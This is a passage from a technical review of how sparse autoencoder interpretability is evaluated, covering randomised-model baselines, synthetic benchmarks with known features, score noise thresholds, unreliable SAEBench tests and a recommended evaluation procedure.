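In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on the activations. The randomised models can't predict text, so their features can't reflect anything learned from it.

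Among the larger models, features from untrained models scored about as well on the fuzzing test as features from trained ones. Heap and colleagues then gave a trained model a new random vector in place of every token, so that the same word never produced the same input twice. Fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect features that respond to nothing consistent, but it can't show whether the model learned what a feature responds to.

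One likely reason is that different words still produce different activations in a random network. An SAE can learn a feature for the token "bridge" from those activations, and another language model can easily describe that feature. The description is correct, but the pattern comes from the input text.

To look for this, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens, which is low if the feature fires on only a few. In trained models, the average entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. They recommend measuring how abstract features are as well as how easy they are to describe. Entropy alone isn't enough to measure abstractness, because it was also high when the tokens were replaced with noise.

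How serious the problem is depends on the model and the test. The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether features return when training is repeated, and this test also separated a trained GPT-2 from a random one. Translation, which Heap and colleagues didn't try, should be another good test, since we wouldn't expect a feature tied to the English token "bridge" to fire on a Chinese sentence about a bridge.

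### Data with known features

Researchers can know which features an SAE should find if they generate the activations themselves. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 directions had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

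The researchers then made some directions occur more often than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%. The SAEs found the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones. The Claude dictionaries also lacked features for rare concepts, but there the researchers could check only concepts they had thought of.

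A dictionary can reconstruct activations from the wrong directions. For example, among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Using that direction accounts for 0.34², or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. Repeatedly adding the best direction for what remains, until 20 are in use, leaves less than a tenth of the squared length, even if none of the 20 generated the vector.

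An ordinary SAE chooses its features all at once, but Matching Pursuit SAEs choose them one at a time, which lets them search more thoroughly for combinations that reconstruct the input. According to *SynthSAEBench*, they use the overlap between directions to improve their reconstructions without learning the true features. An improvement in explained variance may therefore come from a better search instead of better features.

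Korznikov and colleagues generated independent features in an unusually crowded space, so their conclusion that more realistic data would only be harder doesn't follow. With 20 directions active in 100 dimensions, a reading of one direction whose true strength is about 1 includes random interference of about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44, from the other 19. With 160 active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be about 0.26. Crowding can't fully explain the low recovery, though, since TopK recovered nearly everything when all directions were equally common.

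Even with a known answer, the ranking of designs is unsettled. *SynthSAEBench* uses more realistic data, in which some features occur together and some fire only when a more general one does. Its own results put Matryoshka SAEs first at matching the true directions. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the four designs on the same benchmark with the settings from their own experiment, Matryoshka came last:

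| SAE, at an L0 of 20 | Explained variance | Average similarity to the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 |

The training settings or the way of matching features to directions may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, the benchmark supports Matryoshka SAEs less strongly than its original results suggested. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models. On Gemma, partly frozen TopK SAEs compared with fully trained ones about as well as partly frozen SAEs of other designs did.

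Failure on synthetic data is easier to interpret than success. The data in *SynthSAEBench* satisfies the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so a design that can't find the features there is unlikely to work on a real language model. Even if it does find them, it could still fail on a real model that represents some concepts in other ways.

### How much a score varies

Chanin, who helped to create both SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*, also audited six of SAEBench's tests. He first scored the same SAE five times on each test, changing only the random seed of the test. Any variation in the scores is therefore noise. If s is the standard deviation of a test's scores, the smallest difference between two single scores that counts as reliable is

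$$\Delta^* = t\, s\sqrt{2}$$

The factor √2 accounts for the noise in both scores. The value of t is 2.78 for 95% confidence when s comes from only five runs. The threshold is therefore about 3.93 times s.

On RAVEL's cause score, s was 0.019, so the threshold is 0.075. Suppose one SAE scores 0.68 and another 0.72. The difference of 0.04 is only about half the threshold, so a researcher can't tell which SAE is better. Averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 0.043, which is still slightly too high, and five runs lower it to about 0.028. (These values follow from Chanin's formula for repeated runs. The multipliers he gives in the text are smaller.)

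| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability, 1,000 features | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause score | 0.676 | 0.075 |
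| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

RAVEL's combined score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, varies far less between runs than the cause score does. This must be because the cause and isolation scores vary in opposite directions. A run that changes the target attribute more often may also disturb other attributes more, which leaves the average almost the same.

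The steady interpretability average is consistent with the results of van der Ben and colleagues, whose averages also held steady while the scores of individual features changed.

These thresholds also apply to the frozen baselines. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 features per SAE for interpretability. When Chanin used 200, the standard deviation was about 0.01, which implies a threshold of at least 0.04. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is smaller than that, so the test can't show that full training helped. It also can't show that frozen and fully trained SAEs are equally good, since a real difference of this size would be hard to detect.

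A comparison between two designs depends on the random seed used to train each SAE as well as on scoring noise, and the thresholds don't account for variation between seeds.

### Two scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, scoring them repeatedly during training. A useful score should rise as an SAE learns, but the scores from both classifier-based selectivity tests could fall.

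The spurious correlation removal score fell with training in both BatchTopK SAEs, even at the usual setting of 10 ablated features. The targeted probe perturbation score improved with training when Chanin ablated few features, but fell in all four SAEs when he ablated 50 or more. Anyone who relied on these scores could conclude that training had made the SAE worse.

That conclusion could be right, since training might improve reconstruction while making features less selective. Chanin therefore also used synthetic data, where he could build a perfect dictionary from the true directions and their exact activations. On spurious correlation removal, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features ablated, the score correlated at −0.64 with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation scores had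 almost no correlation with recovery at the test's usual setting (−0.03).

The correlations changed when Chanin altered the synthetic data. For spurious correlation removal at its usual setting, they ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so the exact values don't mean much for real language models. But ranking a perfect dictionary low is a serious fault in a test, and Chanin's advice to avoid both tests seems justified.

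### Similar dictionaries and conflicting rankings

Researchers usually want a test to show whether a small change in an SAE's design helped, and rarely need one to tell a good SAE from a terrible one. Chanin therefore compared how different tests ranked the same SAEs, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests give the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For example, the orders A, B, C, D and B, D, A, C have a correlation of 0.

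The average correlation between tests was 0.44 across the four SAEs with different designs or sparsity levels, but 0.08 across four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one training setting. Even two versions of the same test, sparse probing with one feature and with ten features, had a correlation of −0.4.

A correlation based on four SAEs is imprecise, and tests of different qualities don't have to agree. The four SAEs may also have been almost equally good. To see how much of the variation was real, Chanin trained each Matryoshka variant three times and checked 34 scores. Only seven showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the noise. Four of these measured reconstruction or how many features ever fire. The other three were the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one feature, the same test with five features, and RAVEL's combined score.

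Nine of the 34 scores picked a different winner in each of the three training runs. With four variants, random choices would give three different winners about 38% of the time, so Chanin treats this result as an illustration, not as separate evidence.

### The tests that held up

The 113-dataset version of sparse probing did best overall. Its scores had little noise, improved during training and could separate different designs. The larger number of datasets probably helps, as does adjusting each classifier's penalty to the data. But the scores depend only on when features fire, so they stayed the same after Chanin shuffled the directions.

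Ordinary sparse probing was also fairly reliable. On synthetic data, its scores correlated with recovery of the true directions at 0.48 to 0.87 for most concepts made from features the dictionary had room for. But in the simplest version of the test, nearly every SAE scored over 99% accuracy, even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can therefore identify a poor SAE but has trouble ranking good ones.

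RAVEL's combined score and the average interpretability score were stable and improved with training. Chanin couldn't check either score against a known answer, because RAVEL needs a real language model and interpretability scoring needs real text. He also couldn't check how well the tests rank SAEs on models other than Gemma 2 2B.

### What a careful evaluation should include

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the results test by test. Combined with the findings of Heap and colleagues and Chanin, this suggests the following procedure for a claim that an SAE has learned meaningful features:

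1. Train the frozen and partly frozen versions on the same data with the same settings, and report their scores next to the real ones. Each SAE took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so the extra cost is modest.
2. Train another SAE on a randomised copy of the language model. Compare how abstract the features are as well as how well their descriptions predict when they fire.
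3. Use at least one test that involves the features' directions, such as RAVEL, and check that its score falls when the directions are shuffled.
4. Repeat both the training and the scoring with several seeds. Report a difference as an improvement only if it is larger than the variation between runs.
5. Test the design on synthetic data with both common and rare features. Report how many it recovers as well as the explained variance, and try more than one set of training settings.

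This procedure evaluates a whole dictionary. An individual feature can score badly even when the average is high, so a feature that someone wants to rely on, for example to detect deception, still needs its own tests.
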